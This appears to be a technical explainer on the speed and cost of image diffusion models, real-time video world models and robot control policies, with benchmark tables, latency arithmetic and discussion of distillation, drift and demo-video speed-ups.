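*An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed Alibaba's 6-billion-parameter Z-Image model on one H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Generating a 1024 × 1024 image took 20.12 seconds with 100 passes through the model, probably 50 steps with two passes each for guidance, and 0.95 seconds with 4 passes. These times imply that each pass takes about 0.2 seconds and everything else takes about 0.15 seconds in total, which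 is under 1% of the slower time but about 16% of the faster one.

### Making each pass cheaper

A 1024 × 1024 image has more than a million pixels, so most models work on a compressed version. In Z-Image, an encoder network shrinks each side eightfold during training, and the diffusion network then groups the result into 4,096 tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. A separate decoder takes about 92 ms to expand the finished result into the full-size image. Stronger compression would leave fewer tokens to process but lose fine detail.

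Jiang, Du and colleagues got around this limit by training the model on compressed images, then converting it to produce pixels directly and gradually enlarging the area each token covers to 32 × 32 pixels. With a quarter as many tokens, a pass took about 45 ms, and a much smaller decoder took 6 ms. Training on pixels from the start worked less well with the same compute. Tokens of 64 × 64 pixels degraded the details again.

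| Version of Z-Image | Passes | Seconds per image | GenEval | LongText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 100 | 20.12 | 0.751 | 0.933 |
| Pixels | 100 | 4.56 | 0.764 | 0.925 |
| Compressed, distilled | 4 | 0.95 | 0.763 | 0.864 |
| Pixels, distilled | 4 | 0.20 | 0.770 | 0.873 |

*Results from Jiang, Du and colleagues. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects, and LongText whether it renders long passages of text correctly. Higher is better.*

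Image models also benefit more from faster arithmetic than language models do. A language model usually fetches all its parameters to write one token, but Z-Image processes 4,096 tokens each time it fetches them. By the 2N rule, a pass takes about 49 trillion operations, or 50 ms at the H800's peak speed, while fetching the parameters at 16 bits takes less than 4 ms. Arithmetic speed is therefore the bottleneck, and it has improved much faster than memory bandwidth. Because one image already keeps the chip busy, a provider gains less from batching, and most savings in computation should lower both the price and the wait.

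The measured 200 ms per pass is four times the theoretical minimum because Jiang, Du and colleagues used no special software optimisations. Better software can recover some of that time. Modular, which sells such software, reports cutting the time for a FLUX.2 image from 13.3 to 3.3 seconds on the same B200 chip. Storing the numbers in fewer bits also speeds up generation. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* reports speed-ups of up to 1.6 times at 8 bits and 2.7 times at 4 bits on consumer graphics cards.

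### Using fewer passes

Better solvers reduce the number of passes without retraining. The simplest solver keeps the same direction throughout a move. A better one estimates how the direction is changing, so it can take longer moves. Solvers can't remove the blur from a single long move because the network is still predicting an average.

Generating an image in four passes or fewer usually requires distillation, in which a student network learns to do in one pass what its teacher does in many. The student can be as large as the teacher. In progressive distillation, the student learns to match two of the teacher's steps with one of its own, then becomes the teacher for the next round. Four rounds reduce 64 steps to 4. Consistency training instead teaches the network to predict the same finished image from every point on a path from noise to image, including the noisy end, so that it can cover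 most of the path in one step.

Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to tell the student's images from real ones, while the student learns to make images that the second network can't distinguish. A blurry average is easy to detect, so the student has to produce one sharp image. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes adversarial methods that produce an image in one to four steps. Their students also learn to reproduce the teacher's guided result with one pass per step instead of two, which saves computation in addition to the reduction in steps.

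Distribution matching distillation also lets the student take its own path, but it compares the full range of images that student and teacher produce. It tries to minimise

KL = average over the student's images x of [log p_student(x) − log p_teacher(x)]

where p is the probability of producing an image. The result is zero if the two models produce every image equally often, and it grows when the student makes images that the teacher rarely would.

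Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large model, but developers can estimate which change to an image would reduce the difference. The pseudocode in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) shows how. The student makes an image, and the program adds fresh noise to it. Two denoising networks then predict the clean image: the teacher, and a copy of the teacher that keeps training on the student's output. The student's image should change by

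(teacher's prediction − copy's prediction) / average distance between the image and the teacher's prediction

If the copy predicts a brightness of 0.7 for a pixel and the teacher predicts 0.6, the student's images tend to be too bright there, and training makes them darker. Once the student's images are as varied and realistic as the teacher's, the two predictions agree and the correction disappears. The developer has to run three networks during training, but the user runs only the student.

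### How much comes from the chip

Timings of FLUX.2 klein, a family of small image models from Black Forest Labs, roughly show how much of the speed-up comes from distillation and how much from hardware. Jiang, Du and colleagues measured 20.25 seconds for the undistilled version with 100 passes on an H800, and 0.92 seconds for the distilled version with 4 passes. Black Forest Labs reports less than 0.5 seconds for the distilled version on a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip.

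- Distillation: 20.25 / 0.92 = 22 times as fast
- Newer chip: 0.92 / 0.5 = at least 1.8 times as fast
- Together: 22 × 1.8 = at least 40 times as fast

The speedups multiply, so it is fairer to compare them in doublings of speed. Distillation gives about 4.5 doublings and the chip about 0.9. Comparing seconds saved would be misleading because whichever change comes first seems to save more. The chip saves 0.4 seconds after distillation but would have saved about 9 seconds before it. The chip's factor is only approximate because Black Forest Labs and Jiang, Du and colleagues also used different software.

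Nvidia's data-centre chips have become 62% faster at arithmetic each year, and at that rate a 22-fold speed-up would take more than six years. Cheaper compute still contributed indirectly, by reducing the cost of training both the teacher and student models.

Using less chip time also lowers the price. At the October rental rate of $2.74 an hour for an H100, 20.25 seconds of chip time costs 1.5 cents and 0.92 seconds costs 0.07 cents. Runware's *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B* lists a four-step image at 0.078 cents, close to the cost of renting the chip alone.

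### What few-step models lose

Distribution matching tends to reduce variety because the formula averages only over images that the student makes. Suppose the teacher draws cats facing left and right equally often, and the student draws only those facing left. The student makes each of its images twice as often as it should, so the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty for an image that the teacher would almost never make has no upper limit. The student can therefore keep its penalty fairly low by making only images that the teacher often makes, even if it leaves out half the cats.

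*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) tested how distillation affects image variety by distilling FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step student with different training objectives. Distribution matching and adversarial objectives both reduced the range of images. The paper also compared released models and found a similar loss in most few-step models, with one consistency-trained model as an exception. Black Forest Labs likewise says the undistilled versions of FLUX.2 klein produce more varied images than the distilled versions.

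Distillation can also make fine detail less accurate. In the Z-Image results above, it lowered the long-text score from 0.933 to 0.864, although the score for getting the right objects rose slightly. It also lowered FLUX.2 klein's long-text score, from 0.546 to 0.476. A four-step model may therefore be a poor choice for a poster with three paragraphs of small print, even if it is fine for a landscape.

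Later methods recover some of the variety. *1.x-Distill* (2026) traces much of the loss to the teacher's guidance, which pushes the student towards a few typical images while the image is still mostly noise. Turning guidance off during that phase made the results considerably more varied without lowering their quality. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* corrects only the student's first step, a small fix that could work well if most of the variety is lost in that step.

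Image quality has recovered more clearly. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows people two images for the same prompt and turns their votes into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer a model's image about 64% of the time. These are some of its ratings from late September 2026:

| Model | Release of the fast version | Rating of the full version | Rating of the fast version |
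|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large | February 2024 | 838 | 721 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 839 | 828 |
| Z-Image | December 2025 | 876 | 941 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 902 | 941 |
| Cosmos3-Super | July 2026 | 986 | 971 |

The fast version of Stable Diffusion 3 Large would lose about two votes in three to the full version, while more recent fast versions come close to the full model or beat it. Distillation alone probably doesn't explain why some fast versions beat the full model. Developers often add other training at the same stage, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for images that score well. Voters see only one image from each model, so the ratings would not reveal whether a model draws nearly the same cat every time it is asked for one.

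### The fastest and best models of 2026

On December 3, 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 Image, which it calls the fastest frontier image model. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) reports that the model makes a one-megapixel image in 2.7 seconds in its fast mode and 3.2 seconds in its quality mode. Editing an image takes 4.0 or 4.5 seconds. Making a 16-megapixel image takes at least 13 seconds, about five times as long for 16 times as many pixels.

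OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, released in September, had the highest ratings that month. Its two versions, Sunburst and the smaller Flare, were rated 1195 and 1189, a difference well within the margin of error. Moda, a design company, measured a median of 22 seconds per image for Flare. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says Sunburst takes longer than Flare, which has up to 50% lower latency than its predecessor, GPT Image 2.

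| Model | Rating | Price per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1189 | $0.211 at the top setting | 22 s |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, quality mode | released after the ranking | $0.030 | 3.2 s |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, fast mode | released after the ranking | $0.015 | 2.7 s |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 941 | $0.015 | under 0.5 s on a GB200 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 941 | $0.005 | 0.95 s on an H800 |

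The bottom two times cover only the computation on a chip, whereas someone using an online service also waits for the network and sometimes for other users' requests. Flare's time may also have been measured at a lower quality setting than its rating and price. The differences still matter to someone refining an image, because ten attempts take almost four minutes at 22 seconds each, about half a minute at 2.7 seconds, and two seconds with the fastest version of Z-Image, which could redraw the image while the user types the prompt.

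The price of generating an image of a given quality has fallen, as it has for text. FLUX.1 [pro], released in August 2024, has a rating of 890 and a listed price of 5 cents per image. By July 2026, a version of Pruna AI's P-Image-Ideogram had a rating of 916 and cost 0.3 cents per image. The price therefore fell about 4-fold a year, although this estimate rests on just two models. But the best models have become more expensive. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 HD cost 8 cents per image, compared with 21 cents for GPT Image 2.5 at its top setting.

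List prices can also differ a lot from the cost of the computation. Black Forest Labs charges 1.5 cents for an image from FLUX.2 klein 9B, about 19 times Runware's price. It charges less, 1.1 cents, for an image from the undistilled version, which needs far more computation.

### Why some leading models are still slow

Some image models generate an image one token at a time, as a language model generates text. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro is one example, according to a guide from the University of Virginia. This design makes it easier to combine understanding and generating images in one network, but memory again limits the speed. With the 8-gigabyte language model from the previous section, an H100 needs at least 2.4 ms per token. At that rate, 4,096 image tokens would take almost ten seconds, while Z-Image processes all 4,096 in each pass and needs only four passes.

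OpenAI has disclosed little about how its image models work. It charges for their output by the token, at $30 per million according to the reseller APIYI, so a 21-cent image corresponds to about 7,000 tokens. If the model generates those tokens one by one, which the billing doesn't prove, such an image would take about 23 seconds at 300 tokens a second.

Some models also reason before they generate an image. GPT Image 2 can plan the image, search the web and check its own work, according to BestHub's *How OpenAI’s Images 2.0 Ushers in the “Thinking” Era*. This helps with requests such as infographics, where a factual error would make the image useless. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Images 2.0 Is a Real Leap With a Real Price Tag* reports that a complex image can take minutes. Distilling the image-generation stage would not shorten the planning or the search.

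Slow models can still serve many people. OpenAI's users create more than 3 billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second.

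## Video and simulated worlds generated as the user watches

A person refining an image can wait three seconds for it, but a video at 24 frames a second needs a new frame every 42 ms. Several systems released in 2026 come close to that rate or beat it, some on a single gaming graphics card. These systems, which developers call world models, let the viewer move through the scene with a keyboard. Many of them generate frames in groups, so they take about a second to respond to a key press even though the picture moves smoothly.

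### Why ordinary video models can't respond

Most video generators are diffusion models that remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so the first frame is ready only when the last one is. In each pass, every frame draws on the frames before and after it, which keeps objects and movement consistent. *ABot-World-0* (2026), the ABot-World Team's technical report on one of the new systems, explains that this makes it difficult to release frames one at a time.

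Suppose a model generates a ten-second clip in 50 passes that each take one second. The viewer waits 50 seconds, and by then the model has fixed all ten seconds of the action. A faster chip would shorten the wait, but the model would still finish the clip before playback, so the viewer could not change the action by pressing keys while watching.

Large video models are also very slow. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which the full version of LingBot-World, a world model, made 0.6 one-minute videos an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or one every 100 minutes.

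### Making the frames in order

Developers usually build these systems by converting an ordinary video model. The Robbyant Team's *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) describes this process for LingBot-World. The team trained a video model on clips that grew from 5 to 60 seconds, so that scenes would stay consistent for longer, and added small layers that feed in key presses and camera turns. It then changed the model so that frames within a short chunk still influence one another, but later chunks can't influence earlier ones. The system can therefore finish a chunk, show it, read the latest key presses and start the next one.

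Earlier chunks no longer change, so the system can keep their intermediate results in a KV cache, as a language model does.

Each chunk would still take dozens of passes, so developers distil the slow model into a student that needs only a few. For *Matrix-Game 4.0*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) first trained a slow model that generates video in order, then used consistency training to cut the number of passes to four and distribution matching to reach one or two. The full LingBot-World has two 14-billion-parameter networks, one for the early passes that set the layout and one for the later passes that add detail. Its live version is built from the layout network alone, which saves memory but loses some fine detail. The team added adversarial training on real videos to recover part of that detail.

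A model that continues from its own frames compounds its own mistakes, a problem developers call drift. If each chunk came out 1% more colourful than the last, colours would be 2.7 times as strong after 100 chunks. Ordinary training does little to prevent drift, because during training the model always continues from real frames and never has to recover from a flawed one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix-Game 3.0*, put typical mistakes into the training data. They recorded the difference δ between what the model predicted and the real frame, and used

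altered frame = real frame + γδ

as the history for later examples, where γ sets the size of the error. Many developers instead let the student generate a long stretch of video from its own frames during training, then use the teacher to correct the result. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that continuing this training with a teacher that handles longer clips reduced drift considerably.

Drift remains a problem in some systems. Qian and colleagues scored image quality in the first and last ten seconds of one-minute videos. On the easier camera paths, HY-WorldPlay's score fell from 70.1 to 46.5, while Matrix-Game 3.5's fell from 73.8 to 70.6. However, they tested Matrix-Game 3.5 before distillation, so the live version may drift more. The ABot-World Team ran its model for a whole day and found the scenes still recognisable in sampled frames, but it measured and compared drift over only 60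 seconds.

### Making each chunk faster

A system that needs only a few passes can still be too slow to run in real time. Zhang and colleagues started with a four-pass model and timed it on one RTX 5090, a gaming card, as they added each improvement.

| Improvement, added to those above it | Frames per second | Delay from key press to frame |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes, full decoder | 4.5 | 1,110 ms |
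| Smaller decoder | 6.5 | 867 ms |
| Faster position calculations, stored text results | 15.4 | 551 ms |
| 8-bit parameters, one command to start the whole network | 24.2 | 466 ms |
| One pass instead of four | 51.2 | 376 ms |
| Input and output handled during computation | 57.7 | 367 ms |
| Merged kernels | 65.8 | 121 ms |
| Faster cache and attention | 83.4 | 112 ms |

The frame rate rose 19-fold without a newer chip. Going from four passes to one roughly doubled it, and the other changes together raised it almost ninefold. With so few passes, the card had been idle much of the time, waiting for the computer's main processor to start each kernel.

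Merging kernels raised the video model's frame rate by only 14%, from 57.7 to 65.8 frames a second, but cut the delay by two thirds. This is probably because the game itself ran at 60 frames a second. At the lower rate the model was slightly slower than the game, so frames would have piled up in a queue, and at the higher rate the queue would have disappeared.

The decoder alone can limit the frame rate. Wang and colleagues' full decoder took 0.76 seconds to produce 17 frames at 720p, or about 22 frames a second. A version with 75% of the network removed took 0.13 seconds, or about 130 frames a second, but its picture was less accurate, with a mean squared error about 1.8 times as large.

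ABot-World-0 initially ran out of memory on an RTX 5090. With a smaller decoder, it fit and generated 9.1 frames a second. Quantizing most of the diffusion network to 8 bits raised the rate to 12.4, and a 4-bit version with faster position calculations reached 15.8.

### A smooth picture with a slow response

Small models can run on older cards. DreamForge-World, built on a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, makes 14 to 15 frames a second on an RTX 4090 (Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy, 2026, *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*). The table compares it with other systems from 2026 and with Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a leading closed system from 2025.

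| System | Parameters | Resolution | Frames per second | Chips | Response delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | not published | 720p | about 24 | not published | not published | Wang and colleagues |
| LingBot-World, live version | 14 billion | 480p | 16 | one multi-GPU machine | under 1 s | *Advancing Open-source World Models* |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 5 billion | 720p | up to 40 | 9 data-centre GPUs | not published | Wang and colleagues |
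| DreamForge-World | 1.3 billion | 480p | 14 to 15 | 1 RTX 4090 | not published | Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy |
| OmniDreams, one camera | 2 billion | 720p | 68 | 1 GB300 | 0.12 s to make a chunk | *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| ABot-World-0 | 5 billion | 720p | up to 16 | 1 RTX 5090 | 1.2 s | *ABot-World-0* |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 5 billion | 720p | up to 20 | 1 H100 | not published | Qian and colleagues |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | 5 billion | 480p | 83 | 1 RTX 5090 | 0.11 s | Zhang and colleagues |

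Matrix-Game 3.0 generated 40 frames a second using eight GPUs for the diffusion network and a ninth for the decoder, or about 4.4 frames a second per GPU, although Ayupov and Markov-Tsoy list it as running in real time on one. Four months later, Matrix-Game 3.5 generated 20 frames a second on a single H100, with a model of the same size and at nearly the same resolution. Better chips can't explain much of that gain. A far more expensive chip also doesn't always increase speed much, as DreamForge-World reached only about 19 frames a second on an H100.

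The closed systems still kept scenes more consistent over time in the ABot-World Team's own tests. Genie 3 scored 0.61 and HappyOyster, another model of unpublished size, scored 0.63, compared with 0.50 for ABot-World-0. But ABot-World-0 followed commands more accurately than Genie 3 and about as accurately as HappyOyster.

Response delay depends heavily on the size of a chunk. If a system makes n frames at a time and f frames a second, each chunk takes n/f seconds. A key press usually arrives while a chunk is in progress, so it has to wait for that chunk to finish and for the next one to be ready:

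n/f ≤ delay ≤ 2n/f

ABot-World-0 generates video in chunks of 12 frames. At 16 frames a second, each chunk takes 0.75 seconds, and the average delay between a user's input and its effect on screen should be about 1.1 seconds, close to the reported 1.2. A delay that long would make it hard to steer a car.

*NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, tested two chunk sizes on the same chip. Chunks of 8 frames took 263 ms and chunks of 12 took 396 ms. The frame rates were almost the same, at 31 and 30 frames a second, but the user had to wait about 50% longer for each of the larger chunks.

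Developers accept the delay because larger chunks are more efficient. A system that makes one frame at a time can respond in the next frame, but it has to run every denoising step for each frame. Generating a chunk at once spreads that work over several frames and tends to give smoother motion.

Matrix-Game 4.0 uses chunks of only four frames. An ordinary game engine handles the rules and layout of the world and draws plain coloured blocks, which the video model turns into detailed scenery. Similar systems respond more slowly. Magpie, for example, takes about 1.55 seconds, including 0.83 seconds to prepare 20 frames in the game engine before the video model can start. Zhang and colleagues measured their own system's delay from an actual key press but estimated several other systems' delays as two chunk times, the upper limit given above, so Matrix-Game 4.0's lead may be smaller than it looks.

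### How much of the past a model can keep

In DreamForge-World, new trees can appear in a scene while the viewer is turned away, because the model has no lasting record of what it generated. Keeping such a record takes memory and time.

Matrix-Game 4.0's network has 30 layers and represents each group of four frames with 405 tokens. For every token, each layer stores two lists of 3,072 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, four frames take up

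30 × 405 × 2 × 3,072 × 2 bytes ≈ 149 megabytes.

At 60 frames a second, a complete record of earlier frames would fill the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory in about 15 seconds, even if the model itself took up no space. The model would also have to draw on more frames for each new chunk, so the frame rate would fall as the session went on.

The simplest solution is to delete old frames. The one-camera version of OmniDreams keeps only the last 24, which cover less than a second of driving. This keeps the compute per frame constant, but anything out of view for longer than that can look different when it reappears.

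Other systems keep older frames and retrieve only the useful ones. Matrix-Game 3.0 picks the frames whose camera view overlaps most with the current one. Calculating the overlap exactly on the CPU limited the system to 6.6 frames a second, while estimating it from sample points on the GPU allowed about 40. Matrix-Game 3.5 retrieves small patches instead of whole frames. It works out where each patch lies in three dimensions and uses only the patches visible from the new viewpoint. During training, the extra material makes the input at most about 2.3 times as long.

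Camera positions can miss useful frames, for example when the estimated positions are wrong. *Wonder* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the entire cache and gives each chunk a short numerical summary. The model compares the current chunk with these summaries and reads a fixed number of the best matches in full. It makes 16 frames a second, and its delay stays stable as the video gets longer. The stored cache keeps growing, however, so the method limits computation better than it limits memory use.

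Matrix-Game 4.0 avoids part of the problem because the game engine tracks every object, including those out of view. A door the player has opened stays open even if no stored frame shows it. But someone has to build the game, and Zhang and colleagues trained a separate video model for each game, using hundreds of hours of matching footage.

### Testing a driving model in generated video

A developer can't fully test a self-driving car on recorded video, because the recording stays the same whatever the car does. Nvidia built OmniDreams to generate video that responds to the car's decisions. The driving model, Alpamayo 1, receives camera images and plans a path. A simulator, AlpaSim, moves the car along that path, and the system draws a simple map of the new view, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. OmniDreams turns the map into the next camera images in two denoising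 steps and sends them to Alpamayo 1.

Existing simulators can reconstruct a street from recordings, but they are poor at showing areas far beyond the recorded route or conditions very different from those recorded. OmniDreams was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving and takes a written description of the weather and lighting, so a developer can test the same junction in sunshine and in snow.

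The simulator waits for each set of images before it moves the car again, so slow video would make a test take longer without making the simulated car react late. Generating video in chunks does limit how often the car can react, because its path has to stay fixed for a whole chunk. At 30 frames a second, the one-camera version's 8-frame chunks last 0.27 seconds and the four-camera version's 16-frame chunks last 0.53 seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 15 metres in 0.53 seconds, so it could go that far before responding to a child who runs into the road.

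Other road users in the simulator also follow paths taken from recordings or similar sources prepared in advance. A real driver might brake when the test car cuts in, but a car on a fixed path would not, so some of the simulated collisions might never happen on a real road.

Nvidia also retrained OmniDreams to drive. In preliminary tests, its collision rate was 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with about five times as many parameters. This suggests that learning to generate video of traffic also helps a model drive in it. The result does not show that a car that passes a test in generated video will be safe on a real road. To test that, developers would have to compare the same driving model's failures in both settings.

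### What an hour of generated video costs

An hour of live 720p video from Matrix-Game 3.5 costs $2.74 in chip rental at the October rate for one H100. That is slightly less than OpenAI charges for an hour of conversation with GPT-Live. Matrix-Game 3.0 needs nine H100s and would cost about $25 an hour. These figures assume that each viewer has the chips to themselves and that no chips sit idle, so a real service would probably cost more to run. Someone who already owns an RTX 5090 can run Matrix-Game 4.0 for the price of the electricity.

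Converting models to generate video live has lowered the cost as well as the delay. The full LingBot-World would need 100 hours on eight H100s to make an hour of video, at a cost of about $2,200. If the live version also runs on eight H100s, an hour of its video costs about $22, a hundredth as much, but the image quality is lower.

When no one is waiting for a test, running it slowly can make it even cheaper. OmniDreams generates 12 frames a second for each of four cameras on one GB300, and 105 on sixteen. Ornn's September price for a B200, $6.75 an hour, is a rough and probably low estimate of the rent for a GB300. At that price, an hour of simulated driving at 30 frames a second would cost about $17 on one chip and take two and a half hours. On sixteen chips it would take 17 minutes but cost about $31, because the chips spend part of their time exchanging data. A developer with thousands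 of scenarios to test would spend less by running them in parallel, each on its own chip.

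## Why robot demonstrations were shown sped up

Videos of robots folding clothes or sorting objects have often played at two to ten times actual speed because the robots were slow. Part of the delay came from waiting for a model to compute the next movement, and faster chips can shorten that wait. But the robots also copied the slow movements of human operators, had to retry after failures, and could move only so fast before they dropped or hit things.

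### How developers showed their robots

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *VLASH* that developers often speed up demonstration videos by 5 to 10 times to make the motion look smooth. Six months earlier, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) called speed-ups of 2 to 10 times common practice in *DemoSpeedup*, citing the robot-learning projects Diffusion Policy (2023), π0 (2024) and DemoGen (2025).

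Speeding up a video hides pauses as well as slow movement. At ten times speed, a one-second pause takes up two or three frames of a 24-frame-a-second video, so it looks like a slight hesitation. If the video has a speed label, a viewer can work out the real time. For example, a 30-second clip at ten times speed covers five minutes of work.

Some developers now also publish videos at true speed. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a November post, shows hours of work by a model newer than π0 and links to a real-time version of each video. Speeding up a video can also be a convenience for viewers, since few would watch a long recording, such as 13 hours of a robot making espresso, in full.

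### Where a robot's time goes

If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and resetting the scene takes no time, then

average time per completed task = (time moving + time paused for computing) / success rate

Suppose a person can fold a towel in 20 seconds by hand but takes 50 seconds with a remotely operated robot. A robot that copies the operator also moves for 50 seconds, pauses for another 25 seconds to compute, and succeeds in half of its attempts.

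| Change to the robot | Moving | Paused | Success rate | Average time per folded towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 s | 25 s | 50% | 150 s |
| Instant computing | 50 s | 0 s | 50% | 100 s |
| Moves as fast as a person | 20 s | 25 s | 50% | 90 s |
| Fails less often | 50 s | 25 s | 90% | 83 s |
| All three | 20 s | 0 s | 90% | 22 s |

Even an infinitely fast chip would make this robot only 1.5 times as fast. A video of the original robot would have to play at almost seven times normal speed to match the robot with all three improvements.

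The share of time a robot arm spends paused depends heavily on the computer. In the vla.cpp tests, pauses took up about 8% of the arm's time on the fastest computer and 75% on the slowest. Tang and colleagues measured a 32 ms pause between half-second movements on an RTX 4090, which is about 6% of the time. A robot with a card like that may still be slow, but mostly for reasons other than these pauses.

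Cheaper compute can shorten the pauses directly. It can also make extra training affordable, which can help the robot move faster or fail less often, but it can't make the motors stronger.

### RT-2 had to compute every movement separately

Google's RT-2 shows how computing alone can slow a robot. To build it, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained existing vision-language models to write robot commands in the same way as text. Each command consisted of eight numbers: one for whether to stop, six for how to move and turn the gripper, and one for how far to open it. The model had to run again for every command, so its computing speed limited how fast the robot could move.

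The largest version had 55 billion parameters, which Brohan and colleagues believed was more than ten times as many as any earlier model that controlled a robot directly. Google ran it on four AI chips outside the robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The large version returned one to three commands a second, while a version with 5 billion parameters returned about five. The large version was more capable, but a 60-command task would take it 20 to 60 seconds, compared with about 12 seconds for the smaller one.

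Later developers avoided much of this problem by changing the models. π0 has about a twentieth as many parameters as the largest RT-2, and it predicts a sequence of movements in each run. A robot that gets 25 movements from one run needs far fewer runs. Faster chips also helped. Long pauses return when developers use a very large model. Williams reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had to pause for seconds at a time to compute a robot's next movement.

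### Slow movements copied from people

Most VLAs learn by imitating recordings of people operating robots remotely, so they also learn the operators' pace. Guo and colleagues found that even operators with over 100 hours of practice could not move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. Operators often can't see the scene from every side or feel what the gripper touches. The robot's arms also differ from their own, and the equipment responds with a delay.

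Playing back a trained model's movements at double speed makes the model less reliable. In simulated tests by Guo and colleagues, this lowered the average success rate of a model called ACT from 77% to 69%. A robot can usually move faster while carrying a pen through the air, but it may need the original speed to put the pen in a cup.

DemoSpeedup finds the parts of a recording that a robot can safely hurry through. It first trains a model on the original recordings and has it predict the next movement many times at each moment. It then measures how much the predictions vary, using their entropy:

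H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the estimated probability of movement a. High entropy means that many different movements would do, so the program removes more of the recorded movements from that stretch. Low entropy suggests a delicate step, where it removes fewer. A second model then learns from the shortened recordings.

To speed up part of a recording threefold, DemoSpeedup makes three shortened copies that start one frame apart. Every camera image appears in one of the copies, so the speedup doesn't discard useful images. Without this step, ACT's average success rate on two simulated tasks fell from 56% to 29%.

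Guo and colleagues also tested the method on a two-armed humanoid, with 100 recordings for each task. These are the results for ACT:

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a cup | 16 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19.5 s | 8.3 s |
| Sort bottles | 29 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 56.8 s | 20.4 s |
| Disconnect the battery of a toy bomb | 7 of 27 | 6 of 27 | 42.1 s | 26.3 s |
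| Put away kitchenware | 6 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 66.3 s | 27.3 s |
| Scan bags on a conveyor | 18 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 13.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Same, with the belt twice as fast | 2 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 12.7 s | 6.3 s |

The robot became 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast, with the smallest gain on the toy bomb task. Speed mattered most on the fast conveyor, where the original model could rarely keep up. Success rates on the toy bomb and kitchenware tasks improved little and stayed below 30%.

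*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the original recordings and changed how the robot carries out its movements. The system shortens the time for each movement but slows down for delicate steps, such as closing the gripper. It also trains the model on the positions the arm actually reached, because the arm lags behind the operator's commands by an amount that changes with speed. A stiffer controller makes the arm follow the planned path more closely. Each new plan continues the previous one, unless the arm has strayed too far from it.

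In simulation, SAIL ran five tasks at 1.2 to 4.0 times the speed of the recordings. On a task that involved picking up a can, it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 5.5 for an ordinary diffusion model, but its success rate was 92% instead of 97%. On seven tasks with real robots, SAIL was 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the recordings and succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts. An ordinary diffusion model at the same fivefold speed setting succeeded in 34 of 70. This comparison didn't include a normal-speed run, so it doesn't show how much reliability the robots lost by moving faster.

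Tang and colleagues used a simpler method that combines several small movements into one larger one. Together with their method for computing during movement, this let a robot sort cubes and put them in a box twice as fast with no loss of accuracy. Stacking cubes needed more precision, and the robot could do it only about 1.5 times as fast without failing more often.

### Motors, momentum and a limit set by delay

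If a robot follows the same path c times as fast, its acceleration at each point rises by a factor of c². At twice the speed, the motors need four times the force to accelerate the arm, not counting gravity and friction. The arm also has four times as much kinetic energy, so it hits an object or a person much harder.

In simulation, Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues found that the faster robot sometimes threw the can out of the work area. When a real robot wiped a board, SAIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 for the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the stiff controller could not adapt to constant contact with the board at high speed. A faster chip would not reduce the can's momentum, though better training might teach a robot to slow down before letting go.

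Computing delay can become a problem again when the robot moves faster, because it uses up its planned movements sooner. To avoid running out, SAIL needs

minimum time per movement = delay / (movements predicted − movements carried over from the last plan)

Suppose each movement lasts 50 ms in the recordings, and the model takes 300 ms to produce a plan of 16 movements. If 4 of those are carried over from the last plan, each plan adds 12 new movements. Each movement must then last at least 300 / 12 = 25 ms, so the robot can work at most twice as fast as in the recordings. Cutting the delay to 150 ms would raise the limit to four times. A chip that is fast enough for a slow robot may therefore be too slow for a faster one.

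### Practice reduces failures and wasted movement

A robot trained only by imitation often fails because its mistakes add up. If it grips a coffee filter holder at a slightly wrong angle, it is in a situation that its training recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reduced these failures with reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts.

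Their method, Recap, gives the robot a score of −1 for every step it takes and a large penalty if it fails. A second network, the value function, looks at the scene and estimates how many steps remain. Recap can then judge a stretch of movement by its advantage:

advantage = score during the stretch + value at the end − value at the start

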